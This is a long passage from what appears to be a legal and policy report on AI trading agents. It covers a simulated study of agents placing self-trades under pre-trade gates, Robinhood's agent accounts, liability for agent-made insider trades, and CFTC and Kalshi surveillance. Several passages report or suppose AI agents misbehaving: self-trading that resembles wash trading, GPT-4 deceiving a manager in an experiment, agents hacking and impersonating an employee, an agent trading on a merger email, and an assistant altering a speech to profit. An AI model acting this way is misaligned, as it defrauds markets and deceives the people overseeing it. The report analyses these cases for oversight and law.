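Models were also only moderately good at recognising market abuse. Luo and colleagues marked 900 trades in synthetic records and asked the models whether each belonged to a manipulative pattern, such as spoofing or trading with oneself. They scored the answers with F1, which falls if a model misses abusive trades or flags innocent ones. Kimi scored 70.9%, Fable 70.0% and Astra 60.6%. A simple statistical classifier, which had the advantage of 900 labelled examples, scored 89.2%. Kimi found 91.7% of the abusive trades, but about 40% of its flags were false alarms.

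Some of the models' apparent skill came from account names that gave away the trader's role. When the researchers replaced them with neutral names, the scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. None of the five patterns in the test was insider trading.

### TradeGauntlet's gates, alerts and costs

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, tested both an agent and the controls around it. They ran 1,680 simulated sessions, 1,440 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with its Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted twelve simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model saw the order book (the list of waiting buy and sell orders), its own open orders, its completed trades and the reasons any of its orders had been rejected. It then replied with new orders.

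In half the sessions, the model had to buy 40 lots, or units, as cheaply as possible. In the other half, it acted as a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. Some prompts described only the task, and others added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

The researchers compared sessions with and without a pre-trade gate. The basic gate checked each order separately. It rejected orders that were more than twice the size other traders typically showed at the best prices, would add a third price level to the agent's orders on one side of the market, or would trade against the agent's own waiting orders. A stricter gate also limited the total size of the agent's waiting orders on each side. Both gates could block new orders from an agent that had cancelled more than 90% of its recent ones. The researchers chose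 these limits themselves, although the limits serve much the same purpose as the pre-trade checks that brokers must run.

Surveillance alerts came after the orders. Three of the four alert rules covered variations of spoofing, and the fourth flagged any trade in which the agent was both buyer and seller.

Nandi and colleagues measured how much of its legitimate task the agent still completed with a control in place. For market making, they counted two-sided fills, which are the smaller of the quantities bought and sold. A market maker that buys 25 lots and sells 20 has 20 two-sided fills. Without a measure of task completion, a gate that rejected every order would look perfect because it would produce no alerts.

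### What the controls changed

Neither model triggered an alert on the buying task, with or without a gate. Sonnet bought nearly all of the 40 lots and Haiku about 60%. The stricter gate reduced the share Haiku bought by about 5 percentage points.

Every alert in market making was for a self-trade, in which an agent buys from itself. This can happen by accident when prices move, for example if an agent's old offer to sell at $10.02 is still open when it sends an order to buy at $10.02. Self-trading deliberately to make a market look busy is wash trading, which is illegal, but the alert does not show whether the agent intended it.

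| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-trade | Average two-sided fills (lots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Stricter | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Stricter | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Stricter | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
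| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Stricter | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The stricter gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by 3.2 lots, or about 15%, across both prompts combined, and by about 21% in the task-only sessions. Most of this loss had little to do with self-trades. Of the gate's 89 rejections of Sonnet's orders, 63 came from the limit on price levels, 16 from the ban on self-trades and 9 from the cap on total size. A gate that blocked only self-trades would probably have removed the same alerts with a smaller loss of fills.

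The gate rejects every order that would cause a self-trade, so the self-trade alert can never go off behind it. The 16 rejections show that Sonnet was still sending such orders, so the absence of alerts does not mean it had improved. An operator should therefore count rejected orders as well as alerts when judging how careful an agent is.

In a separate part of the study, Nandi and colleagues found that trading patterns can exploit weaknesses in the alert rules without triggering an alert. Over 240 rounds, they asked Sonnet to help look for such patterns, and it refused every time, though they tried only one prompt.

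The experiment used two models from one company and one wording for each prompt. Between 7% and 8% of the sessions were incomplete because the model sent at least one reply that the simulator could not read, and the researchers left those sessions out of their paired comparisons. The market was much simpler than a real one, with one instrument and one account under test.

### How far written instructions help

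The one-sentence conduct reminder had mixed effects. Without a gate, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions when given only the task and in 2 of 30 when also given the reminder, with no detectable loss of fills. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder. With it, Haiku's fills fell by 2.8 lots, roughly a fifth of its usual total, with no detectable reduction in alerts.

Wang's agent reliably followed its 30% cash rule, which reduced the portfolio's largest fall from its peak by 9.4 percentage points. But Wang found that rules of this kind changed how much stock the agents held, not which stocks they picked. A ban on insider trading has to change which stocks an agent picks, and only when the agent has inside information.

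Across these experiments, a written instruction works best when it sets a requirement the model can easily check, such as a share of cash. It is less reliable when following it means giving up profit, and it may not help at all if the model doesn't identify when it applies. Instructions can reduce the number of bad orders an agent attempts, but a gate still has to block the rest.

### What an order does not reveal

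TradeGauntlet's agents saw prices, orders and trades, but no emails, deal documents or tips. Because they had no material nonpublic information, the experiment could not show whether they would misuse it.

Order checks would also struggle to catch an agent that traded on inside information. Suppose two funds' agents each buy 500 shares of the same company at $40. One agent has estimated from public accounts that the shares are cheap, while the other has read a draft merger agreement in a client's folder. The orders match in instrument, direction, size and price, so a check that uses only those facts must treat them alike. A week later a bidder offers $52 a share and each fund has gained $6,000, so comparing profits wouldn't distinguish the trades either. That would require a record of what each agent had read.

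Such an order would easily pass TradeGauntlet's gates because it is small, sits at one price and does not match another of the agent's own orders. It would not trigger the spoofing alerts either, because the agent has not cancelled any orders. Buying is also the most obvious way to use a merger tip, and it was the task on which neither model triggered an alert.

Some insider orders look unusual. Panuwat bought short-dated options minutes after learning about a takeover, and Van Dyke bet only on "Yes". Surveillance staff can search for trades like these once the news is public. But an agent that trades hundreds of stocks every day might buy the takeover target's stock in its usual order size, and neither the order nor its timing would stand out.

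A gate that enforces a restricted list can stop the second agent only if compliance staff have already added the target to the list. If the agent found the agreement before anyone in compliance knew it was in the folder, the order will go through. A gate on a share account also cannot stop the agent from buying an event contract on the same merger through another broker.

Conversely, perfect information barriers would not have prevented any of Sonnet's self-trades, which did not involve confidential information. An operator therefore needs to test both the agent's orders and its use of information.

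The two tests could share a simulator. Before the agent handles real money, an operator could run sessions with and without a fictitious merger memo among the agent's documents, just as it might later rerun a disputed trade. In some runs the memo should carry no confidentiality warning, since a real one may not.

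## Robinhood's agent accounts and who is liable for a customer's agent

The agents in those experiments traded with simulated money, mostly for imaginary firms. Since 27 May 2026, customers of Robinhood, a large US retail broker, have been able to let an AI agent trade with their own savings. Unlike a bank or a fund, these customers have no compliance department.

### How a customer connects an agent

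In the original version of the product, the customer connects an outside agent, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, to Robinhood. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes how to do this through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside apps and services. The customer adds Robinhood's address to the agent's settings, logs in to authorise the connection, and opens a separate "Agentic" account. The agent can place orders only in that account, but it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

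Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools from the product's early months. An agent can use them to look up prices, simulate an order to see any warnings, and place or cancel the order. None of the ten records the agent's reason for trading or what it has read, so if an email prompts an order for 200 shares, Robinhood receives the order but not the email.

At launch, Robinhood (2026) limited agents to shares and promised options, crypto, event contracts and futures later. It soon added options and then began adding crypto, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*. If Robinhood keeps the rest of its promise, a retail customer's agent will be able to trade shares, futures and event contracts through one broker.

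The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. Robinhood had 27.7 million customers in total. A Robinhood vice president said some people mainly used their agents for research, and others were making different agents compete.

A customer can review an agent's action before it happens, but an agent told to act without approval can trade without confirmation. By October 2026 Robinhood was also advertising its own in-app agents, with a choice of models. In *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood promises that approval of each trade is "turned on by default", but it is unclear whether that default also covers outside agents. Robinhood's separate Cortex assistant is stricter. Under its terms, it executes nothing until the customer taps a final confirmation button.

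Robinhood notifies the customer after each trade and provides a button to disconnect the agent, but no broker can undo a completed trade just because the customer disconnects it. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* applied to employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, not to customers. Under that agreement, automated tasks could run as often as every minute, and switching the agent off did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received.

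The separate account also caps how much of the customer's money the agent can lose, as long as the agent doesn't borrow or make riskier options trades. It does much less to prevent insider trading, since a few thousand dollars is enough to buy shares before a merger.

Crowdfund Insider names Webull, Public.com and eToro among the platforms with related services. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket let customers' software place orders through public APIs, so an agent can trade event contracts there without a product like Robinhood's.

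### Responsibility under the terms

Robinhood tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible" for their agents' trades and that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. Its terms for employee testing went further and made testers fully responsible for manipulative orders "regardless of whether you intended it".

Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, think the customer disclosures suggest that the user is responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the AI. A contract can settle whether Robinhood or the customer bears a trading loss, but it cannot make the customer liable for every violation. The SEC is not a party to it, and accepting responsibility for an agent's trades does not show an intent to defraud. The contract also cannot release Robinhood from its own legal duties, because section 29(a) of the Exchange Act voids any agreement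 to waive compliance with the Act.

The disclosures could still be useful evidence, because a customer who has accepted a warning that agents "may behave in unexpected ways" cannot easily claim that she was unaware of that possibility.

### The customer whose agent read her email

Suppose a woman works in the finance department of a listed company in California. Without telling her employer, she has let her personal AI agent read her work email so that it can draft replies. She has also connected the agent to a Robinhood account, asked it to buy shares likely to rise within a month, and told it not to seek approval.

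At 11 pm a colleague emails her that their company is about to acquire a smaller listed company. She is already asleep. At 6:35 the next morning, five minutes after the New York market opens, the agent buys 200 of the smaller company's shares at $50. Ten days later the companies announce the deal at $65 a share, and she has gained $3,000.

The purchase is hers, the information is MNPI, and she owes her employer a duty not to use it for herself. Her state of mind is harder to establish because she was not aware of the merger when the agent bought. The awareness standard therefore helps the SEC only if a court treats what the agent processed as something she knew. That argument seems harder to make against an individual than against a firm, where the SEC can at least look for an employee who knew.

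The SEC would do better to argue that she was reckless, which depends on what she expected to find in her inbox. If she belonged to the deal team and knew the papers were coming, giving the same agent her inbox and a brokerage account looks reckless. If she had never received deal information and the colleague chose the wrong address, she was probably just careless. Many finance employees would be somewhere between the two, for example because they see draft results every quarter. (If the deal were a tender offer, Rule 14e-3 would make the SEC's case easier.)

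Requiring approval would not necessarily have protected her. If the agent had asked her to confirm the purchase "ahead of the merger", she would have known about the merger when she approved the trade. If it had mentioned only "strong momentum", she would have approved an insider trade without knowing it, much like the manager whom GPT-4 deceived in Apollo's experiment. Approval helps prevent insider trading only if the request shows what information the agent relied on.

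Her position changes when she wakes up, sees Robinhood's notification and reads the email. Keeping the shares is not a new purchase or sale. But if she leaves the agent running and it buys another 200 shares the next day, she will have known about the merger and been able to stop the purchase. She should disconnect the agent and get legal advice before making any further trade in the stock.

If the SEC proves a violation, it can recover the $3,000 profit and seek a penalty of up to three times that amount, or $9,000. A criminal conviction would require proof that she acted wilfully, which is unlikely for the first purchase.

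### Her employer

Under the misappropriation theory, the employer is the victim of the trade. The employee also traded for herself, so the usual rule that an employer is liable for what employees do in the course of their work would probably not apply.

The SEC could instead try to treat the employer as a control person, someone with power over the person who broke the law. Section 20(a) of the Exchange Act makes a control person liable along with the violator, unless it acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Section 21A has a separate test for insider-trading penalties, which requires more than an employment relationship. The SEC must show that the employer knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the employee was likely to trade illegally, and failed to take appropriate steps beforehand.

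If the employer is a broker or investment adviser, the SEC can instead show under section 21A that the firm knowingly or recklessly failed to maintain the policies required by section 15(g) or section 204A, and that this failure substantially contributed to the trade.

The maximum penalty for a control person is the greater of three times the trader's profit and a fixed sum. Congress set that sum at $1 million, and inflation adjustments have raised it to more than $2.5 million. Her employer could therefore face a maximum penalty more than 250 times her $9,000 profit. A court would be unlikely to impose anything like that for one trade, but a firm cannot assume an employee's agent is harmless just because the account is small.

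Manabat discusses "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use at work without authorisation. He cites an IBM-sponsored study in which 80% of American office workers used AI in their jobs but only 22% used only tools their employers provided. In separate research, 38% of employees shared sensitive work information with AI tools. An employer would struggle to argue that such use was unforeseeable, but knowing that staff use unauthorised AI is very different from knowing that a particular employee is likely to commit insider trading. The SEC's case would be much stronger if the IT department had seen an outside agent reading a finance mailbox, learned that it could also trade, and left it connected.

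The company's directors could also face a *Caremark* claim under Delaware law for failing to oversee a serious business risk. Manabat thinks such claims might become a way to police AI risk, though he acknowledges that shareholders rarely win them.

### Robinhood as the broker

Control-person liability is a poor fit because a broker does not ordinarily control a customer who makes her own investment decisions. Section 15(g) does not help much either, because it concerns the broker and its associated persons, not retail customers.

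Under section 20(e) of the Exchange Act, the SEC can also sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to another person's violation. Robinhood certainly assisted the purchase, but it saw only a small order for an ordinary share. The order would probably have passed the Market Access Rule's automatic checks. And if the customer was merely careless, Robinhood did not assist a violation, because the customer did not commit one.

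Robinhood is more likely to face liability for ignoring warning signs. Brokers must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury, including those they have reason to suspect involve insider trading. The customer's $10,000 purchase exceeds that threshold. One well-timed trade would not usually justify a report, but a series of purchases shortly before mergers might.

An in-app agent could give Robinhood more information. If a customer types, "My employer is about to buy this company. Should I buy shares?" and Robinhood keeps the conversation, it has a record of the tip. Under the employee-testing terms, Robinhood logged prompts, outputs and the agent's actions, partly for compliance monitoring. If it does the same for customers, regulators may ask why nobody searched the logs. Even for outside agents, Robinhood said at the launch that support staff could review what a customer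 had asked an agent to do. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that it does not monitor or audit agents, although reviewing a disputed trade afterwards differs from watching every trade.

The in-app agent also weakens Robinhood's argument that it only provides access to the market. In the test version, another company supplied the language model, while Robinhood supplied the tools, memory and connection to the account. The Husch Blackwell lawyers ask whether a system that recommends or makes trades for a retail user is giving investment advice, and if so, who the adviser is. In its testing terms, Robinhood denied that the agent gave advice or recommendations, but a regulator would look at what the agent did.

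### The developer and the model provider

The company that built the agent may be different from the company that runs its language model. Neither bought the shares, and neither would normally owe a duty to the customer's employer.

The developer's main exposure to a fraud charge is for aiding and abetting, which again requires a violation by the customer. A developer that advertises that its agent will "trade on your inbox before the market finds out" practically invites misuse, and the SEC could call that reckless. A developer of a general assistant that can read email and use a broker's tools faces much less risk. Even the CFTC's settlement with Edge, which wrote spoofing software for Navinder Sarao, rested on a finding that Edge knew what he planned.

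Registration may be a greater risk for the developer. A developer that takes payment for software that selects investments could be an investment adviser, and some of the software's functions could make the developer a broker. In a statement on 13 April 2026, SEC staff distinguished software that provides an interface from broker functions such as execution, order routing, discretion and custody, according to McDermott's *SEC staff issues statement on broker-dealer registration for crypto user interfaces*. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026) notes that the statement covers only crypto asset securities. By analogy, a developer whose software passes on a customer's exact instructions is safer than one whose agent decides what to buy.

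The model provider is the least exposed to liability of the five. Its servers may have processed the merger email, but its staff may never have read it, and the customer or the developer chose to connect the inbox to the account. In Robinhood's employee test, the provider was Anthropic, whose contract barred it from training its models on testers' data. A provider would be more exposed if its staff discovered that a customer was using the model to trade on secrets and let it continue.

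### If the agent had traded futures

Now suppose the employer is an oil refiner, and the email reports an unannounced plant shutdown. The agent buys two gasoline futures in the customer's personal account. The refiner could lawfully have bought the futures for itself, but an employee who uses her employer's information for her own profit breaches her duty, as Arya Motazedi did.

Rule 180.1 requires intent or recklessness, so the result is the same if she was asleep and had no reason to expect the email. If she had read it before going to bed, she could argue that the agent acted only on public data, and rerun its decision without the email to support the claim. A buyer of shares could not use that argument under the SEC's rule.

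The rules for the other parties also differ:

| | Shares: Exchange Act | Futures: Commodity Exchange Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer or other principal** | Courts generally apply ordinary agency law, which the Act does not spell out. | Section 2(a)(1)(B) makes the principal liable for acts within the scope of a person's job or office. Good faith is no defence. |
| **Control person** | Section 20(a) lets the control person escape by showing good faith and no inducement. Section 21A has a separate test for insider-trading penalties. | Under section 13(b), the CFTC must prove that the control person lacked good faith or knowingly induced the violation. |
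| **Aiding and abetting** | Section 20(e) covers knowing or reckless assistance. Private investors cannot sue. | Section 13(a) requires wilful assistance. Some injured traders can also sue, under section 22. |

Section 2(a)(1)(B) would probably not make the refiner liable here, because she was trading for herself. Suppose instead that she runs the refiner's hedging desk and connects the agent to the company's futures account. A supplier has told her about a pipeline failure on condition that she does not trade on it, and she recklessly lets the agent trade on it. The refiner is then liable for her fraud, even if it had banned such trades and supervised her carefully.

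The section covers an "official, agent, or other person", and a court would probably not treat software as any of these. More importantly, the section only attributes one person's existing violation to another. If the employee was not reckless, there is no fraud for which the refiner could be liable.

A developer is less exposed to aiding and abetting claims in futures cases than in securities cases. If it was reckless about customers' misuse of its agent but did not intend to help them, the SEC could sue it over a share trade, but a CFTC suit over a futures trade would probably fail.

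### When nobody had the required state of mind

In the most innocent version of the merger example, the customer reasonably believed that no deal information would reach her inbox. The SEC then has no violator to charge. Claims against anyone for controlling or assisting her also fail, because they require a violation by her. The SEC can sometimes recover illegal profits from an innocent recipient, but only if someone else broke the law to obtain them, so she may keep the $3,000.

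Michael and colleagues look for the required state of mind in the people around the model. The merger example partly supports this approach because the customer chose the agent's data and set its permissions, though those choices may have been foolish without being reckless. The Husch Blackwell lawyers are more doubtful and say it is unclear who, if anyone, has that state of mind when an autonomous agent makes the decision. They compare the problem to years of inconclusive litigation over whether the developers of crypto protocols are liable for what users do, and suggest that Congress could provide a clearer framework.

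The hack by OpenAI's agents that led Hall to ask about a substitute for scienter is a harder case than the merger email. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), the Second Circuit considered a man accused of hacking into a company's unpublished earnings and trading on them. It held that hacking can be securities fraud if it is deceptive, even if the hacker owes nobody a duty. If an agent impersonates an employee to get the same earnings report without being told to, the hack is deceptive, but no human deceived anyone. Manabat doubts that the SEC would bring a traditional insider-trading case over an autonomous hack, though he expects some liability under the securities laws.

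Manabat recommends that brokers and investment advisers adopt specific policies on AI and insider trading even while the SEC shows little interest, because a later commission may be stricter. This is sensible advice for those firms, but it would not help with a customer who trades at home and has no policies.

Negligence could replace scienter as the standard, and many customers who give one agent both a work inbox and a brokerage account would probably be liable under it. Congress would have to act before the SEC could apply that standard under Rule 10b-5, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that section 10(b) requires scienter. Negligence is already enough under parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act, but these cover only fraud in the offer or sale of securities. The SEC could have tried a negligence claim if the customer's agent had found bad news about her employer and sold the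 employer's shares, but it cannot bring one against her for buying.

Congress could also treat an operator as knowing everything its agent has processed, as Poelzig and Dittrich suggest EU law already does. That would remove the advantage of not looking at what the agent has processed. But it would also make the customer liable for fraud because a colleague mistyped an address, which seems harsh.

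It may be better to make her return the profit without treating her as a fraudster. Section 16(b) of the Exchange Act already requires directors, officers and large shareholders to give their company any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months, whether or not they used inside information. Under a similar rule for agents, she would return the $3,000, and only people who were reckless or worse would be fined. The main objection is that people who lose only the profit when caught still have a reason to take the chance, but anyone who deliberately set up an agent to do so would have the state of mind that existing law requires.

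The gap is narrow. It mainly concerns a first purchase by an individual, or by a firm with reasonable controls, when the buyer had no good reason to expect MNPI. It could still matter a great deal if millions of people connect agents to both their work and brokerage accounts.

### What Congress, the SEC and FINRA have said

On 23 June 2026, Reps. Foster and Sherman led a group of House Financial Services Committee Democrats in writing to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins about these products (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether existing securities law was sufficient. They also asked him to clarify the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026).

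Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports that the lawmakers requested a written response by 31 July. They were worried about agents' errors and brokers' disclaimers, and also that many investors would rely on similar models, whose correlated trades could make markets more volatile. The concerns in Orrick's summary are mainly about investors' losses and market stability, not about confidential information in a customer's inbox.

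The SEC had already moved away from writing AI-specific rules. In June 2025 it withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, which Manabat notes was broad enough to cover both language models and Microsoft Excel. The April 2026 staff statement on crypto interfaces does not settle who is responsible for an agent that buys shares. For 2027, SEC examiners plan to focus on matters such as fee conflicts, complex products and cyber risks (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*).

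FINRA has been more specific about agents. In January 2026 it described how firms were starting to use them and asked members for feedback (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). On 7 December it published its oversight report for 2027 (summarised in Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026). A quarter of member firms told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents can exceed their intended scope and compound their own errors, and that limited auditability can make these risks worse.

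FINRA's suggested practices for AI agents are not new rules, and they appear to be meant for agents that brokers use in their own businesses, not those that customers connect. FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access to systems, keeping detailed logs of what they do, deciding clearly who can shut them down, and keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether. A product like Robinhood's could not follow the last suggestion, because its purpose is to let agents trade.

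The 2027 report also covers event contracts, where FINRA's chief concern is that brokerage employees will trade on MNPI. Some firms allow their staff to trade only nonfinancial contracts, or require them to disclose their accounts and sign attestations. Those firms should also ask about agents. An employee could honestly attest that she has never knowingly traded on a client's secrets, even if an agent connected to her work email has used those secrets to trade in her account.

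## Surveillance of event contracts: Kalshi's disciplinary cases and the CFTC's 2026 rules

An exchange's staff can see that employee's orders but not her email, so they have to judge from the orders, and from whatever else they know about her, whether she traded on inside information. On 25 February 2026 Kalshi disclosed two cases in which it had made such a judgement. *Prediction Market Surveillance* (Swope and Davidson, 2026) reports that no registered exchange had previously taken action against a customer for alleged manipulation of an event contract.

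### The candidate and the video editor

Axios' *Kalshi suspends users for violating its prohibition on trading of non-public information* (2026) reports that Kyle Langford bet about $200 on himself while running for governor of California and publicised the bet in a social media video. Kalshi says its surveillance staff saw the video in May 2025 and immediately froze his account. He admitted that the trades broke the exchange's rules. Kalshi took back $246.36, fined him $2,000 and suspended him for five years.

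The second trader edited videos for the YouTube channel MrBeast. In August and September 2025 he put about $4,000 into contracts about the channel's videos. Kalshi's software flagged him because he won almost every time on outcomes with low market odds. Other customers also reported odd trades they had seen in the exchange's public data. Kalshi found out where he worked and concluded that he probably had access to MNPI. It made him give up $5,397.58 in profits, fined him $15,000 and suspended him for two years.

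Kalshi says its systems flagged the trades in both cases, but its fuller account of the candidate's case mentions only the video. Next Event Horizon's *Kalshi Banned A Politician Who Bet On Himself* says a reporter had also published the candidate's story nine months before Kalshi disclosed it. Both men were fairly easy to catch, since one advertised his trades and the other kept winning, but someone who places a single bet and says nothing about it is much harder to find.

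### Secret information and influence over the outcome

The editor's case resembles Arya Motazedi's because both men allegedly used an employer's information for themselves. CFTC staff said the editor's trades could be misappropriation in violation of Rule 180.1.

Rule 180.1 generally lets people trade on their own information, and the candidate's campaign plans were his own. *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) explains that he broke a Kalshi rule against trading a contract whose outcome the trader can directly or indirectly influence. Neither the Commodity Exchange Act nor the CFTC's rules specifically ban this, though CFTC staff warned that his conduct could still count as fraud or manipulation.

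A candidate has more control over losing an election than winning it, because he can withdraw. If "No" contracts on his victory trade at 40 cents, he can buy 10,000 of them for $4,000, withdraw from the race and collect $10,000. Other traders then lose $6,000 to someone who decided the result, even though he breached no duty of confidence.

A general ban on trading where one has influence would be unworkable in ordinary futures, because a large refiner's output affects the price of gasoline and the refiner still needs to hedge. In event contracts, however, one person's decision may settle the whole contract, and an exchange can write a rule for those contracts without disturbing anyone else's hedging. Giancarlo and colleagues point out that federal law then requires the exchange to enforce the rule as long as it remains in the rulebook.

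An operator therefore has to check each venue's rulebook as well as Rule 180.1. A venue may also be able to discipline a trader more easily than the CFTC can. If the editor's trading agent had found the unpublished videos and placed the bets while he slept, the CFTC would have had to prove that he was at least reckless. Kalshi's published reasoning cites his probable access to the information, not his state of mind. Both suspensions cover indirect access to the exchange, so neither man could lawfully return by having an agent trade through someone else's account.

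### What the CFTC issued in 2026

The CFTC issued advisories, proposals and final rules on event contracts during the year, and they differ in legal force. In an advisory, staff explain how they read existing law. A proposal has no legal effect until the commission adopts it, and a final rule binds people from its effective date.

The Division of Enforcement published the first advisory on the day Kalshi disclosed its cases. Staff listed the offences they could pursue, including misappropriation and wash sales, and reminded exchanges of their duty to keep audit trails, monitor trading and enforce their own rules. The CFTC did not charge either trader, which Swope and Davidson attribute to the small amounts involved. A second advisory, on 12 March, focused on sports contracts and came with a request for comment on possible new rules. Mondaq's *CFTC issues guidance and advanced notice of proposed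 rulemaking* (2026) notes that this advisory created no new legal obligations.

On 22 September the Division of Market Oversight issued an advisory on "mention markets", which are contracts on whether a person will say certain words, attend an event or interact with someone (Newsroom America, *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts*, 2026). Exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that staff now presume mention markets fail that test and expect an exchange to make a stronger case before listing one. The advisory is staff guidance, but an exchange that ignored it would risk a dispute with its regulator.

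Mention markets combine the problems in Kalshi's two cases, secret information and influence over the outcome. A speechwriter knows what is in the speech, and the speaker can add a word on the day. An AI assistant that drafts a chief executive's remarks and also trades event contracts could both know the text and change it. If it had bought 1,000 "Yes" contracts on the word "tariff" at 30 cents each, adding a sentence with that word to the draft could earn its operator $700.

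The June proposal on public interest determinations dealt with which contracts an exchange may list. According to Cahill (2026), the CFTC's existing rule banned five kinds of event contract without the public-interest analysis that the statute appears to require. On 4 December the agency adopted a final version that replaces those bans with a two-step public-interest test, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). The test applies to contracts tied to subjects such as terrorism, war, gaming and unlawful acts, and the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). The rule does not cover who may trade on what information, but it could still affect insider trading because it governs whether exchanges may list contracts on military operations, about which soldiers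 and officials know a great deal in advance.

According to *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026), the CFTC's October measure removing licensed sportsbooks' bets from the definition of a swap was to apply from the day of publication, but its other October measure, which would add event contracts to the definition, is only a proposal. The proposal therefore cannot settle the swap question for the jury in the Van Dyke trial. The CFTC's rules on advertising to retail customers, proposed on 3 December, are not yet binding either.

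### The data rule of 23 November

The CFTC's final rule on data reporting helps surveillance the most. It covers fully collateralised event contracts, for which traders put up their maximum loss in advance. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reproduces the agency's announcement, which describes an "alternate framework" for reporting them. The rule permanently lets exchanges report these contracts much like futures instead of under the heavier rules for swaps, as a series of CFTC staff letters had done since 2017.

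It takes effect in stages. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, gives the first date as 29 January 2027, and Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, sets out the requirements:

- From 29 January 2027, exchanges must publish the time, contract, quantity and price of each trade as soon as is technologically practicable. By noon Eastern time on the next business day, they must also tell the CFTC how each contract settled and which data source decided it.
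- From 26 July 2027, the main requirements on reporting traders' positions apply.
- Twelve months after publication, which means around the end of November 2027, exchanges must start sending the CFTC a customer file by 9 am each day. It must give each trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer. It must also name anyone who guarantees the account or has a financial interest of at least 10% in it.

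The customer file matters because position reports miss small traders. The CFTC proposed a reporting threshold of 125,000 contracts, which would exclude the vast majority of retail customers, according to Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*. At an average price of 10 cents, the MrBeast editor's $4,000 would have bought only 40,000 contracts. But the proposed identity requirement would cover every customer, and the CFTC said it was particularly important for detecting insider trading and following traders across exchanges that list similar contracts.

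The Futures Industry Association (FIA), which represents brokers and exchanges, warned in a July comment letter, *Data Reporting Requirements for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), that brokers' systems may be unable to separate event contracts for special reporting. Those systems generally apply all futures requirements together, including the rules on margin and customers' money, so a broker may not be able to report a swap as a future without also applying the other futures rules to it. FIA wanted the CFTC to adapt the swap reports instead. If FIA is right, the data could be weakest for customers who reach an exchange through a broker, as Robinhood's customers would.

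The rule also does not cover offshore platforms. Van Dyke placed his bets on one, so a customer file at a registered exchange would not have recorded them.

### Would a trader identifier reveal an agent?

The customer file would show whose account placed the order, but not whether a person or an agent chose it, because none of the identity fields that Gayed lists covers software. If a customer places one order by hand and her agent places another, the file contains the same name and employer for both.

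An exchange can learn a little more from how an order arrives. Kalshi can tell orders sent through its programming interface from those that customers enter in its app. CME Group's futures exchanges require each order to carry a mark showing whether a person or an automated system entered it. The mark doesn't distinguish a ten-line script from a language model, or show what either had read. Scopino's 2015 proposal to identify individual algorithms would have provided more detail, but a permanent identifier might be falsely reassuring because an agent's behaviour can change when someone edits its prompt.

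The employer field is probably more useful for detecting insider trading than a label for agents would be. If the finance employee's agent read about her company's merger and bought event contracts on it while she slept, the file would connect a well-timed trade to an employee of the acquiring company. It would also make her look guilty before anyone had asked what she knew.

A developer who supplies an agent in return for a fifth of the profits arguably has a financial interest that the exchange must record in the 10% field. The CFTC could then find every account that shares profits with that developer, though it would still not know which orders the agent had placed.

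### How surveillance finds an informed trader

Kalshi handled about $98 billion of trading in October 2026, according to figures Gayed cites, so software has to do most of the screening of trades. The exchange has its own monitoring system. Front Office Sports' *Kalshi Bans, Fines 2 Traders Who Bet on Inside Information* reports that it also uses the trade-surveillance software maker Solidus Labs and the sports integrity monitor IC360. Most details of these systems are confidential, but such surveillance generally has four stages.

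The exchange begins by linking accounts to people. It checks customers' identities and looks for accounts that share an address, a device or a source of money. Without this step, a trader could split a $50,000 bet across ten accounts and make each one look ordinary. Jon Ruggles, the Delta executive, traded in his wife's name, so a search limited to his own name would have missed those trades. On Polymarket's offshore platform, anyone can follow a digital wallet's trades on a public blockchain, but somebody still has to connect the wallet to a person.

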